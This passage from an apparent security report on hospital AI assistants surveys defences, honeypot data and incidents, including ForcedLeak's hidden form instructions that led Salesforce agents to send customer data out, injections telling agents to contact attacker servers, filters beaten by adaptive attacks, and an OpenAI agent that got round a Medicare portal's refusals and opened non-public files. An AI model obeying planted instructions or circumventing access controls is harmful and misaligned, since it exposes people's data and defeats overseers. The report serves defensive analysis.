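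CaMeL makes an assistant less useful in several ways. Developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program without seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of assistants, calls this a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, partly because it has to write long programs.

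The loss of flexibility is more serious. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramèr argue that systems which fix a plan in advance give up much of what makes assistants useful. If the nurse asks the assistant to read a letter and do whatever it requires, CaMeL cannot make a full plan, because the actions depend on the letter. Ma and colleagues also found attacks most successful on requests of this kind. The hospital might reasonably decide to have a person handle them.

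CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. It protects a nurse from instructions hidden in a stranger's letter, but the planning model follows the nurse's own instructions, so the hospital is not protected if she misuses it. The public assistant mainly needs permission checks, because its attacker is usually the person typing. The staff assistant needs those checks and a way to stop instructions in outside text from running with staff permissions.

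### Are controls inside the model worth having?

Nasr and colleagues judge that several of the defences they tested offer essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. Filters have the same weakness as instructions and training, because most are themselves models that an attacker can fool with the right wording. A counterargument is that these controls still make attacks take more effort and give the people who monitor the system time to notice. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this, describing filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

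The extra time gives defenders more chances to notice an attack. Suppose staff who review the logs have a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt. An attacker who fails 89 times, the average for the text classifier in the email contest, has a 41% chance of staying unnoticed. One who fails 506 times, the average for the judge model, has a 0.6% chance. A control that any determined attacker can eventually beat may therefore still protect the records, provided somebody reads the alerts and acts on them.

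The argument depends on the attacker practising on the hospital's own system. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred to other models at rates of 44% or more, and an attacker who arrives with a method that works 44% of the time will usually need only two or three attempts. An outsider cannot practise on the hospital's staff assistant, but if the hospital bought it from a company with many customers, the attacker may get access to another copy. The public assistant is open to everyone, and a patient attacker can spread the attempts over many visits.

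Controls outside the model also make monitoring easier. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which can reveal an attack early. If the model follows an injection and a permission check blocks the resulting call, the hospital has a clear record that something tried to read a file it shouldn't, whereas the logs may contain nothing unusual if the model ignores the injection.

Controls inside the model can also make an application less useful to honest users. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Spotlighting did not reduce the figure. A hospital therefore has little reason to leave out a measure like Spotlighting, but a filter that blocks half of the staff's work may be harder to justify than a permission check.

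On balance, the evidence supports using both kinds of control but relying on the ones outside the model to keep records from people who should not see them. In the simulations in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, attackers with ten attempts beat a warning in the prompt 99.5% of the time and one of the outside monitors 7.7% of the time. With a compromised model, they beat that monitor 23.1% of the time. These figures are calculations, and nobody had tried the monitor on a real model, but they show that an outside control can limit the damage after the model has failed, though it can have gaps of its own.

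### What permitted users can still take

Permission checks do not stop a nurse, or a thief with her password, from copying every chart on her ward in an evening. The hospital could limit how many different patients each user can look up in a day. With a limit of 40, someone who wanted 3,000 records would need 75 days, which would give the hospital much longer to notice. Emergency staff would sometimes need to go over the limit, so the hospital would need a quick way to raise it, which a thief might also use.

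Permitted answers can also reveal more than the designers intended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that isolating an assistant that analyses a database does not stop information from leaking through the analysis. For instance, a hospital might let managers see totals but not individual records. If a manager asks how many women of a given age in a village have a particular diagnosis, and the answer is one, the manager may know who she is.

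Asking a person to approve each sensitive action can catch some of this, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve things they shouldn't. Approval would not stop a clerk who approves her own requests. If she sells one record a week, all from patients she is entitled to look up, she stays well under any practical limit, and her questions look the same as everyone else's.

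## Observations of attackers in the field

Attackers in contests and automated tests are given their targets, so neither kind of test shows who would attack a hospital's assistant unprompted. Security companies look for such people with honeypots, which are decoy computers that look like real services but hold nothing of value. Honest people have no reason to use a honeypot, so almost everything that reaches it is a scan or an attack, and its owner records it all.

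According to Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the main difficulty in building a decoy is letting attackers do enough that they don't recognise it as fake and leave, but not so much that they can use it to harm someone else. Zenity spread its decoys across several cloud companies and regions, which helps it distinguish internet-wide scans from targeted attacks.

### What the decoys recorded

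GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server. The decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two network addresses accounted for 80,469 of these sessions in eleven days. Whoever used them was looking for badly configured proxies, servers that pass questions to a paid AI service and may let a stranger use it at the owner's expense. The questions were harmless, most often a greeting or a request for the number of American states, and were probably meant to identify the model without setting off an alarm. GreyNoise believes a professional attacker was drawing up a list of targets, since both addresses had previously been used to exploit software flaws.

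A separate campaign tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which would have confirmed an exploitable flaw. GreyNoise thinks the people behind it were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, because they used the standard tools for that work. But it suspects they were stretching the rules, because they ran 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. A single attacker may account for 88% of all recorded sessions, and people who meant no harm may account for some of the rest. The session total therefore reflects the activity of automated tools much more than the number of people attacking.

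*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes attacks on decoys of several programs that developers use to build AI applications. One decoy imitated LiteLLM, a gateway that holds an organisation's keys to several AI providers and forwards requests to them. Attackers had tailored their tools to these products. Those who got into LiteLLM searched the running program's memory for its master key, because no file contained it.

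Wiz also saw prompt injections from attackers who could not see the AI agent's reply. Each injection told the agent to contact a server that the attacker controlled, so a connection meant that the agent had obeyed. In the successful sessions, the attacker then installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Wiz did not capture the injections and inferred their form from what happened on the decoys. Still, this is evidence that people use prompt injection outside laboratories and contests, although these attackers used it to run commands rather than to read documents.

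Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's decoys. Attackers tried to exploit a serious flaw in LiteLLM within five days of it becoming public on 10 April 2026. Nearly 600 requests followed over six weeks, from only eight addresses. In almost 3,000 attempts on another flaw, attackers tried to make LiteLLM send them its keys.

The largest figures come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company that runs a network of decoys called MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts on other technology rose by about 80%. The median time before a new decoy received an attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Part of the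 growth may be due to there being more flaws to exploit, since nearly half of the attack methods used flaws that had become public the same year.

All of these companies sell security products or services, and Zenity says it turns its findings into detection rules for its own product. This commercial interest doesn't make the counts false, and GreyNoise said one campaign was probably the work of researchers when it could have offered a more alarming explanation. But each company chose what to imitate, what to call an attack and which incidents to describe.

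For the hospital, the most useful finding is how quickly attackers discover an exposed server. If the developers of the staff assistant leave its gateway reachable from the internet, a scanner will probably find it within hours, even though the hospital thinks of the assistant as internal.

### Computing, credentials and records

Many of these attackers want free computing. *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (Krebs on Security, 2024) describes how researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to an AWS account in 2024. Within minutes somebody was using it to run a paid sexual chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests to AI models in two days. Zenity found a group running a team of AI agents through one of its decoys after the group had used up its own paid credits. Someone else used a decoy to direct an autonomous hacking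 agent at a French online shop. Okta, which sells sign-in software, cites three cases of AI theft that cost the victims between $25,000 and nearly $1 million.

Credentials give attackers access to computing and much else. Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins at AI systems, including one at RAGFlow, a platform for building RAG applications. The intruder altered RAGFlow to copy the access key whenever someone connected an AI provider. The intruder controlled software that handles an organisation's documents, yet Microsoft found that the attack mainly targeted AI credentials. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* describes a similar case, in which an attacker found sign-in details in publicly readable storage that also held data for a RAG application. The attacker became an administrator of the cloud account in under ten minutes, then ran AI models and started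 an expensive server.

Attackers still seem to target ordinary software as well as AI. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of hijacked computers that searches for AI services and steals cloud keys from them. Researchers found that more than half of its attacks targeted Docker and Jenkins, two common tools for running and building software, while fewer than 1% used the connections through which AI models call tools.

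Attackers can also use stolen API keys to pay for further attacks. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, AWS decoys posing as AI services received requests from agents running on Artex, an open-source program in which AI agents probe a system for weaknesses. The requests included the agents' working notes. According to Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale*, the main operation found exposed AI applications, took their keys, tested them and pooled the working ones to pay for more searching. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists RAGFlow among the targets and includes unchanged default passwords and unfinished installations among the weaknesses. Amazon could not confirm every success recorded in the agents' notes.

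This changes the break-even example, where the fraudster earned 5 cents per question and needed about 16,700 questions to break even. If stolen keys make the questions free and a ready-made tool cuts preparation from $500 to $25, the fraudster breaks even after 500 questions, well within the hospital's cap of 1,000. The prices are still invented, but a cap meant to make attacks unprofitable has to be lower if attackers no longer pay for their own computing.

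There is much less evidence about attackers who want records, partly because the honeypots don't contain any. Honeypots usually imitate the software behind an assistant, such as a gateway or a model server, and seldom a bank's or hospital's assistant with believable records. Someone who wants a minister's diagnosis would not look for it on an anonymous server in a data centre. None of the attacks that GreyNoise, Wiz and Zenity describe resembles SECRET, but their honeypots gave attackers no reason to try it. The lack of such attacks is therefore almost no evidence of how often people try to extract records from a working assistant.

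An intruder who steals credentials may soon be able to use them to reach records as well. One of the intruders Microsoft investigated used stolen connection details to open the gateway's database and copy more keys. At the hospital, an intruder who found the password for the appointments system could read every patient's appointments without querying the model.

### Leaks at the model provider

Unless the hospital runs its own model, each question leaves its systems along with the retrieved documents. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, investigated what happens to such prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that his team sent nearly two million of them to AI services from July to November 2026. The prompts contained canaries, which are fake keys, passwords and web addresses that no legitimate system would use. UA.News'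 *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that each canary went to one provider in one request. If anyone used it, Moore knew which request had leaked.

Moore found signs that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host AI models. The attackers took hundreds of fake AWS keys, tried some of them within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests, including attempts to reach stored files and passwords. Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model, because the provider had rejected them first. Moore infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly have those too.

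Other leaks did not require a break-in. Resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts using its standard logging. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory visited secret web addresses contained in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or retention. OpenRouter, which forwards prompts to many providers, has since dropped three of them, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. It also removed 125 connections from its zero-retention option until they pass checks. OpenRouter says the breach did not involve its systems.

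A thief at the provider bypasses most of the defences in the earlier experiments. The hospital's permission check limits which records a nurse can retrieve, but the records she is allowed to see still go to the provider. A query budget doesn't stop the thief, because the hospital's own users ask the questions. Vetting the hospital's staff doesn't help either, because the thief is at the provider. The staff assistant is probably a better source for this thief than the public one, since it may send a patient's whole history rather than a leaflet or a single appointment.

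Moore advises organisations to run models themselves where they can, and otherwise to buy directly from a major provider rather than through a reseller. His results shouldn't be read as an average for all providers, and a hospital with a direct contract may face a much smaller risk. If the hospital ran the model on its own server, it would avoid this risk but face the kind of attacks that the honeypots recorded, so it would have to keep the server off the open internet and install security fixes quickly.

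The experiment could detect only people who used what they had read. A fake key raises an alarm when someone tries it, but a thief can read a diagnosis without doing anything Moore could have noticed. Software that strips keys from prompts before they leave the hospital also misses diagnoses, because it detects keys by their format and diagnoses have no recognisable format. The hospital could adapt the method by sending test prompts about fictitious patients, each with a unique web address or phone number, and watching for any use of those addresses or numbers.

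Canaries are also cheap to run inside the hospital's own systems. rud.is (2026) describes a decoy that issued 52 fake cloud credentials during three waves of theft. A single rule blocked every action on the account behind the credentials, so the thieves' 25 attempts to use the account failed and left a record of what they had tried.

### Does an attacker still need skill?

The capability scales treat technical skill as rare among attackers. A series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms in the autumn of 2026 makes that harder to assume. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the break-ins exposed personal data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking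 crisis* (Lee, 2026). The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

Investigators found traces of Artex, an agentic tool. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reported further details from the security company CrowdStrike, based on files that the attacker had left open on the internet. The files included records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the attacker ran at least partly with other companies' models. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* describes two of the entry points, a service where outside brokers check the progress of loan applications at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another.

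The attacker's motive is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relays a report that the files showed no specific plan to make money. But The Paypers says that researchers believed, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was financially motivated, and that the attacker had asked Claude where people usually sell Korean breach data. In one session, the attacker also requested a résumé presenting the campaign's results. Both accounts could be right if the attacker stole the data first and thought about buyers later. The break-even formula assumes that an attacker knows roughly what a record is worth, but an attack that costs very little may be worth making just to find out what data it yields.

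South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people hack without specialised skills. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI said in an alert of 13 November that Artex allows people "with minimal technical expertise" to attack several targets at once, and that some attackers had gained privileged access in under three hours. The sectors attacked included health care, government, finance and legal services. CrowdStrike has linked Artex to Vapor Panda, a Chinese group that it says breached about 140 targets in 11 days. A hospital that finds Artex in its logs therefore can't conclude much about who is using it.

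Some agents now seem to work without a person choosing each step. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes one that attacked an AWS decoy. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, and correctly used an unfamiliar tool within 348 milliseconds of reading its description. AWS is moderately confident that the agent was autonomous. A person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and a fixed script could not have used tools that its author had never seen.

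Agents can break into some applications quickly, but they still fail at well-protected targets. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports on agents called Cairn, which attackers directed at East Asian universities in September 2026. In 11 minutes, the agents mapped MONAI Label, an application for AI-assisted medical imaging research, and exploited a previously unreported flaw. They failed to gain control of a database elsewhere despite taking 148 actions over 16 hours, and they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another server without getting in. The operator also took part, connecting the agents to the university's network after the MONAI Label break-in and pointing them at more machines.

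These cases suggest the hospital should assume any motivated attacker can obtain moderate technical skill. The former husband, who scored very low for capability, could now get help with much of what he lacks. In the OWASP scoring, a skill score of 6 means networking and programming skills. Raising the curious employee's skill score from 1 to 6 lifts the average from 2.875 to 3.5 and the likelihood from low to medium. Knowledge of the target and legitimate access are harder to get from a model, so they may now distinguish attackers more than technical skill does.

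### An agent with no motive

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes an incident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was looking up Australian statistics for an internal research task. After the government's Medicare statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests for data, the agent found a way around the refusals and opened non-public files. The agency that runs the portal said the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed patient records, which are on separate systems, and said the models had taken actions it did not intend.

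Nobody stood to gain from what the agent did. A threat model based on who would want the data would have ranked the portal near the bottom, because the files were not particularly sensitive and the government has since published them. IEC 62443's lowest level covers accidents, but it assumes that the people who cause them have no skill. This agent had the capability of a competent intruder, though it was only trying to finish its task. A patient's AI agent might behave similarly if a hospital's public assistant refused to give it a test result, though this is speculation. A permission check would work against such an agent as it does against a thief.

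AI was on the attacking side in both the South Korean bank and Medicare cases, and the systems attacked were not AI applications, though an agent has also entered an AI tool that the consultancy McKinsey built for its staff. The bank and Medicare cases are evidence about the attackers that a hospital's assistants may face, but not about how well a model would resist a request for someone's records.

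### Attackers nobody sees

Much of this information exists because attackers were careless. The person who broke into the Korean banks left files open to the internet, Cairn's operator left a server without a password, and the Artex agents sent their notes to Amazon's decoys. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record, so the record may understate the typical attacker's skill. Some also avoid decoys deliberately. The Hacker News reports that NadMesh stops attacking a computer after ten attempts return no result, because it treats it as a suspected honeypot.

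Victims can miss an intrusion or choose not to disclose it. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* argues that breaches of AI systems can stay out of public view and that most organisations aren't looking for them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the activity in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the activity took place. The thefts at the AI hosts began in July and continued for months.

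None of these methods could detect a nurse who looks up a neighbour or a clerk who sells one record a week. Both have valid sign-ins and would never come across a decoy on the open internet. The designer of the staff assistant assumes that such people are rare, and the field studies neither support nor contradict that. The hospital would have to look for evidence in its own logs, including entries that show any use of decoy patient records.

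## Incidents at services open to the public

Designers of public services expect strangers to use them, some under false names. Reports of real incidents can show whether that caution led to the right controls. Three cases are well documented. In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through a support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner. In 2025, thieves copied business records from hundreds of organisations using access keys stolen from the makers of the chat agent Drift. Also in 2025, researchers demonstrated that a stranger could have stolen sales records by filling in a web form that Salesforce's AI agents would later read.

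### The takeover of Instagram accounts

Meta launched its support assistant worldwide in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would answer questions and also act on requests, such as password resets and profile changes. These actions were available on Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. These users are hard to serve safely because they have lost the usual means of proving who they are.

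Meta had a good reason to automate account recovery. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks. Meta says that in 2025 its automated support increased by 30% the number of users in the two countries who recovered hacked accounts.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path". A locked-out user could ask the assistant for a password reset link by email. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but the bug caused it to send the link to whatever address the person supplied. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the account holder had turned on two-factor authentication.

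An intruder who logged in could read the victim's direct messages, contact details and date of birth without the assistant having to reveal any of them. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that the intruder might also have accessed Facebook or Threads accounts linked to their Instagram account.

According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, Meta's assistant apparently relied on the account holder's usual location as a clue to who was asking, and attackers disguised theirs to match. Location is weak evidence of identity because services that disguise it are cheap and common. Meta's launch announcement had described another AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Disguising the location removes the first of those signs.

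The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Attackers may have known about the flaw before the breach, as Engadget relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) uses internal Meta documents to give a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of which attackers breached. The gap may arise because the count in Meta's letter covers only users whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an intruder had probably entered. The other 14,000 may therefore include many accounts that two-factor authentication protected. Meta also calls its count an upper bound, because some of the people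 who logged in after a reset may have been the rightful owners.

### Resale and political messages

Some of the attackers wanted the account names. Collectors now pay thousands of dollars for the short names, such as common forenames, that Instagram's earliest users claimed, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. People who shared the method on Telegram were also advertising names for sale. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers claimed on Telegram that the stolen names could be resold for more than half a million dollars, though they had reason to exaggerate. Isaac and Tan found that more than 3,500 accounts had lost their user names, as one would expect if many of the thieves wanted to sell them.

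Other attackers wanted an audience. The Obama White House account, unused since 2017, began posting messages that derided Donald Trump and claimed the White House was under Shiite control. Attackers also used a senior US Space Force official's account to compare the war in Iran to American involvement in Vietnam. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the attacker had used this method, so it is a less certain example than the Space Force account.

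The flaw may have gone unnoticed for so long because people who resell names have reason to keep a profitable method quiet, unlike people posting political messages, who want attention. Instructions began to spread widely on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta discovered the flaw. Meta did not explain in its letter how it found out, but the timing suggests that publicity contributed more to the discovery than monitoring did.

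Meta says it disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links it had sent through the faulty path. But The Next Web relays reports that users were still losing accounts on 2 June, and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed then. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims seeking help could find no way to reach a human.

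### Why the attack needed so little skill

A thief who wanted a valuable user name previously had to trick the owner into revealing a password, break into the owner's email, or bribe someone at a phone company to transfer the owner's number. Without the check, thieves could skip most of the effort per victim that, according to Herley, limits targeted attacks. Choosing victims was also easy, because anyone can see that a user name is short.

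The break-even formula shows how profitable this could be, again with invented prices. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes of a person's time, worth $5, and one attempt in 50 produces a name that sells for $2,000. The average return is $40 per attempt, and the thief would still break even if only one attempt in 400 led to a sale. Preparation costs almost nothing once somebody has posted a video of the method.

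OWASP's scales could have underrated the flaw because, as critics say, they give the lowest skill score to attacks that need no skill. An analyst who knew about the flaw in April might have scored motive 9, opportunity 7, size of group 9, ease of discovery 7, ease of exploit 5, awareness 1 and intrusion detection 8. Skill would score 1 because the attackers needed none, making the average 5.875, a medium likelihood. If the scale instead gave 9 to attacks that anyone could carry out, the average would be 6.875, which is high.

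A cap on queries would have done little to stop this attack. The extraction experiments needed hundreds of queries, but this attack took one short conversation per victim, which looks much like a conversation with an honest user who has lost a password. Meta could instead have counted the reset links sent to addresses not already on the account, which would have been zero if the email check had worked. The reported total works out at about 460 affected accounts a day, so a daily count could have exposed the fault almost immediately.

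### Was the model at fault?

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the assistant itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed failed back-end checks and said the AI agent was not the cause. Meta had an obvious interest in defending a product it was selling to other businesses, but its account is quite specific, and it gave that account to state officials in writing.

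The Next Web instead argues that a human support agent would have asked for proof of identity, and that Meta automated the job without keeping that step. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out, however, that attackers also talk human support staff into giving them access to accounts. He considers chatbots similarly eager to help and open to persuasion.

These explanations are compatible. Ordinary software lacked the check, and the model gave strangers a convenient way to reach that software. Willison (2026) commented that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, which seems right because changing an email address is a normal request to make of a support assistant. Training the model to resist hostile instructions would have helped little, because the request was hostile only if the person making it did not own the account, and the model could not determine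 that from the text.

The case supports checking permissions outside the model, but it also shows that developers can get those checks wrong. A hospital would need to test every route by which its public assistant can change an account or look up a record, including routes its engineers wrote for some other purpose.

For example, someone might tell the hospital's public assistant that she has a new phone number and ask it to send her confirmation code there. The software should send codes only to contact details already on the record, however convincing the request sounds. The patient's former husband knows her date of birth and could answer most questions about her, but he could not read a code sent to her phone. This rule makes access harder for patients who really have lost their phones. The hospital could ask them to come in with identification, or could change the number after a delay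 and send a warning to the old one. Either would be slower than Meta's assistant, which typically replied in under five seconds.

Two-factor authentication appears to have been effective. Engadget initially reported that the attack could get past it, but both Meta and the hackers who published the video said that it blocked the takeover. But it protected only people who had turned it on. The hospital can't leave this to patients, particularly if it lets them use the assistant without an account.

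Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and keep the rest of its automated support running, according to internal documents quoted by Isaac and Tan. Meta told Nebraska that it would correct the check before relaunching the recovery tool and would review similar tools on its other services.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

In the Drift case, the thieves did not need to talk to the chat agent. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, which businesses use to deal with their customers. Many of these businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection depended on OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one application use another on a business's behalf without a password. Anyone who obtained a token could use the same access.

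The break-in started in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. According to a Salesloft statement reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to the account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded material, added a guest user and explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

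The intruder then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The intruder counted records of different types, including users and support cases, and ran queries to retrieve their contents. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Larsen and colleagues, who work on threat intelligence at Google, later found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

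The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. Breaking into Salesloft gave the intruder access to hundreds of customers at once, so even a company whose records would not have attracted a skilled attacker on their own was at risk. This matches Schechter and Smith's analysis of packaged systems.

Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, cloud access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare, an internet security and network services company that was one of the victims, says it does not ask customers to send passwords or keys, but people sometimes paste them into support requests while trying to solve a problem. Cloudflare suspects that the intruder will use what they found in targeted attacks on other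 companies.

The Record reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. A hospital's logs could similarly contain passwords, since a patient who can't open a portal might type hers into the public assistant.

The intruder was skilled and patient. The Record describes months of reconnaissance before the theft, and Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder deleted the query jobs afterwards, which did not remove the logs. This attacker would rank well above the Instagram thieves on any capability scale, yet the victims seem to have had no more warning. The intruder took Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

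No defence inside Drift's language model could have prevented this theft. Safer storage of the tokens might have, and narrower permissions would have limited the damage. A chat agent may need to create a record for a new customer or look up an existing one, but it is less clear why it would need to read thousands of old support cases. If the hospital buys its public assistant from a supplier, it should find out where the supplier keeps its tokens, what each token can read and how quickly someone can cancel it. The hospital could also set its own limits on each token, which would help even if the supplier's answers were wrong.

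### ForcedLeak and the public web form

Noma Security, an AI security company, gave the name ForcedLeak to a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma discovered the flaw and told Salesforce about it on 28 July 2025. It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns a public web form into a sales record. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the scale security researchers use to rate severity, which does not measure how many people wanted to exploit it.

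The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce Agentforce was an indirect prompt injection. An outsider would fill in a company's form as if interested in buying something, and include hidden instructions for the AI agent. The entry would then stay in the company's records. According to Apostol (2025), in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, the attack began when an employee later used the agent to process that entry. The agent could then send customer data to an address outside the company. The attacker never had to use the agent or know which employee would open the record.

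The case falls between the two hospital assistants because the form was open to everyone, but the agent that read it did an employee's work and had access to the company's data. A hospital would have the same arrangement if it put a referral or feedback form on its website and staff asked their assistant to process the entries. The designers might give the form very little attention because it contains no AI and reveals nothing to the person who fills it in.

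Salesforce patched the flaw by stopping Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, a spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a website about the company's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Anyone can register a domain once its owner lets it lapse, so a list of trusted addresses protects data only while the organisation keeps checking who owns them.

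Salesforce Ben also lists advice to check form entries and scan them for prompt injection. This probably helps against careless attackers, though the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past similar filters. The restriction on addresses does not depend on recognising the attack, but a hospital would still need something like the privilege-drop rule to stop a hidden instruction from changing a record.

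ForcedLeak was a demonstration, so it is evidence that the route existed but not that criminals wanted to use it. Writing the instructions would have taken some knowledge of how the agents worked. A competitor might have wanted the customer list or a fraudster the contact details, but these are guesses. Salesforce had patched the flaw by 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma reported it.

### Comparing the cases

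Designers of public services generally assume that a visitor may lie. At Meta, the system accepted a lie because a check failed. OpenEvidence's lawsuits allege a similar deception in health care. The Drift and ForcedLeak attacks used routes that designers of public assistants can miss because they tend to think about the person typing in the chat window. The Drift thieves got in through the supplier, and ForcedLeak began in a form that was not part of the chat.

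None of the three cases involved getting a model to copy out its knowledge base, as SECRET does. Attackers may not bother with that while simpler weaknesses are available. Such thefts may also be harder to notice, since nobody loses an account or sees a strange post, and the victim's data stays where it was. These cases are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Published cases also cannot show how common such incidents are. Three serious failures would be alarming among 30 services but much less so among 30,000, and nobody has counted how many comparable services exist. The number of failed attacks is also unknown. The Instagram hackers said that two-factor authentication had defeated them, but they did not say how often. Reporters have nothing to cover when a service's identity checks work, so published cases include far more failed defences than successful ones. They also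 over-represent incidents with famous victims or very large numbers.

None of the three products was built specifically for health care, banking or government, although organisations in those sectors may be among the 700 that the Drift theft affected. Medical records might attract different attackers, but a hospital can still learn from how the controls failed, because an email check or an access token works the same way whatever records it protects.

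| | Instagram support assistant | Salesloft Drift | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | Theft | Theft | Researchers' demonstration |
| Data or power within reach | Password resets, and through them private messages and contact details | Customer records, support cases and some email at other companies | Customer records in Salesforce |
| Probable motive | Selling short names; political publicity | Collecting credentials for further attacks | None observed; the data could interest competitors or fraudsters |
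| Skill needed | Very little | Considerable, with months of preparation | Some knowledge of prompt injection and the product |
| Missing or weak control | A check that the email address belonged to the account | Protection of the tokens and limits on what they could read | A reliable limit on where the agent could send data |
| Time to detection or repair | 44 days from the first reported breach to discovery | About five months from first entry, and 12 days from the first known theft, until the companies cancelled the tokens | Six weeks from Noma's report to the patch |

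## Incidents at AI tools built for staff

Designers of staff tools usually trust their users, unlike designers of public services. That trust rests on three assumptions: only staff can reach the tool, only staff write the text it reads, and staff will not misuse it. Each assumption can fail independently, and each failure lets in a different attacker. Incidents at McKinsey, Microsoft and Binance in 2025 and 2026 tested the first two assumptions, but the third is harder to test from outside.

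### Who can reach the tool

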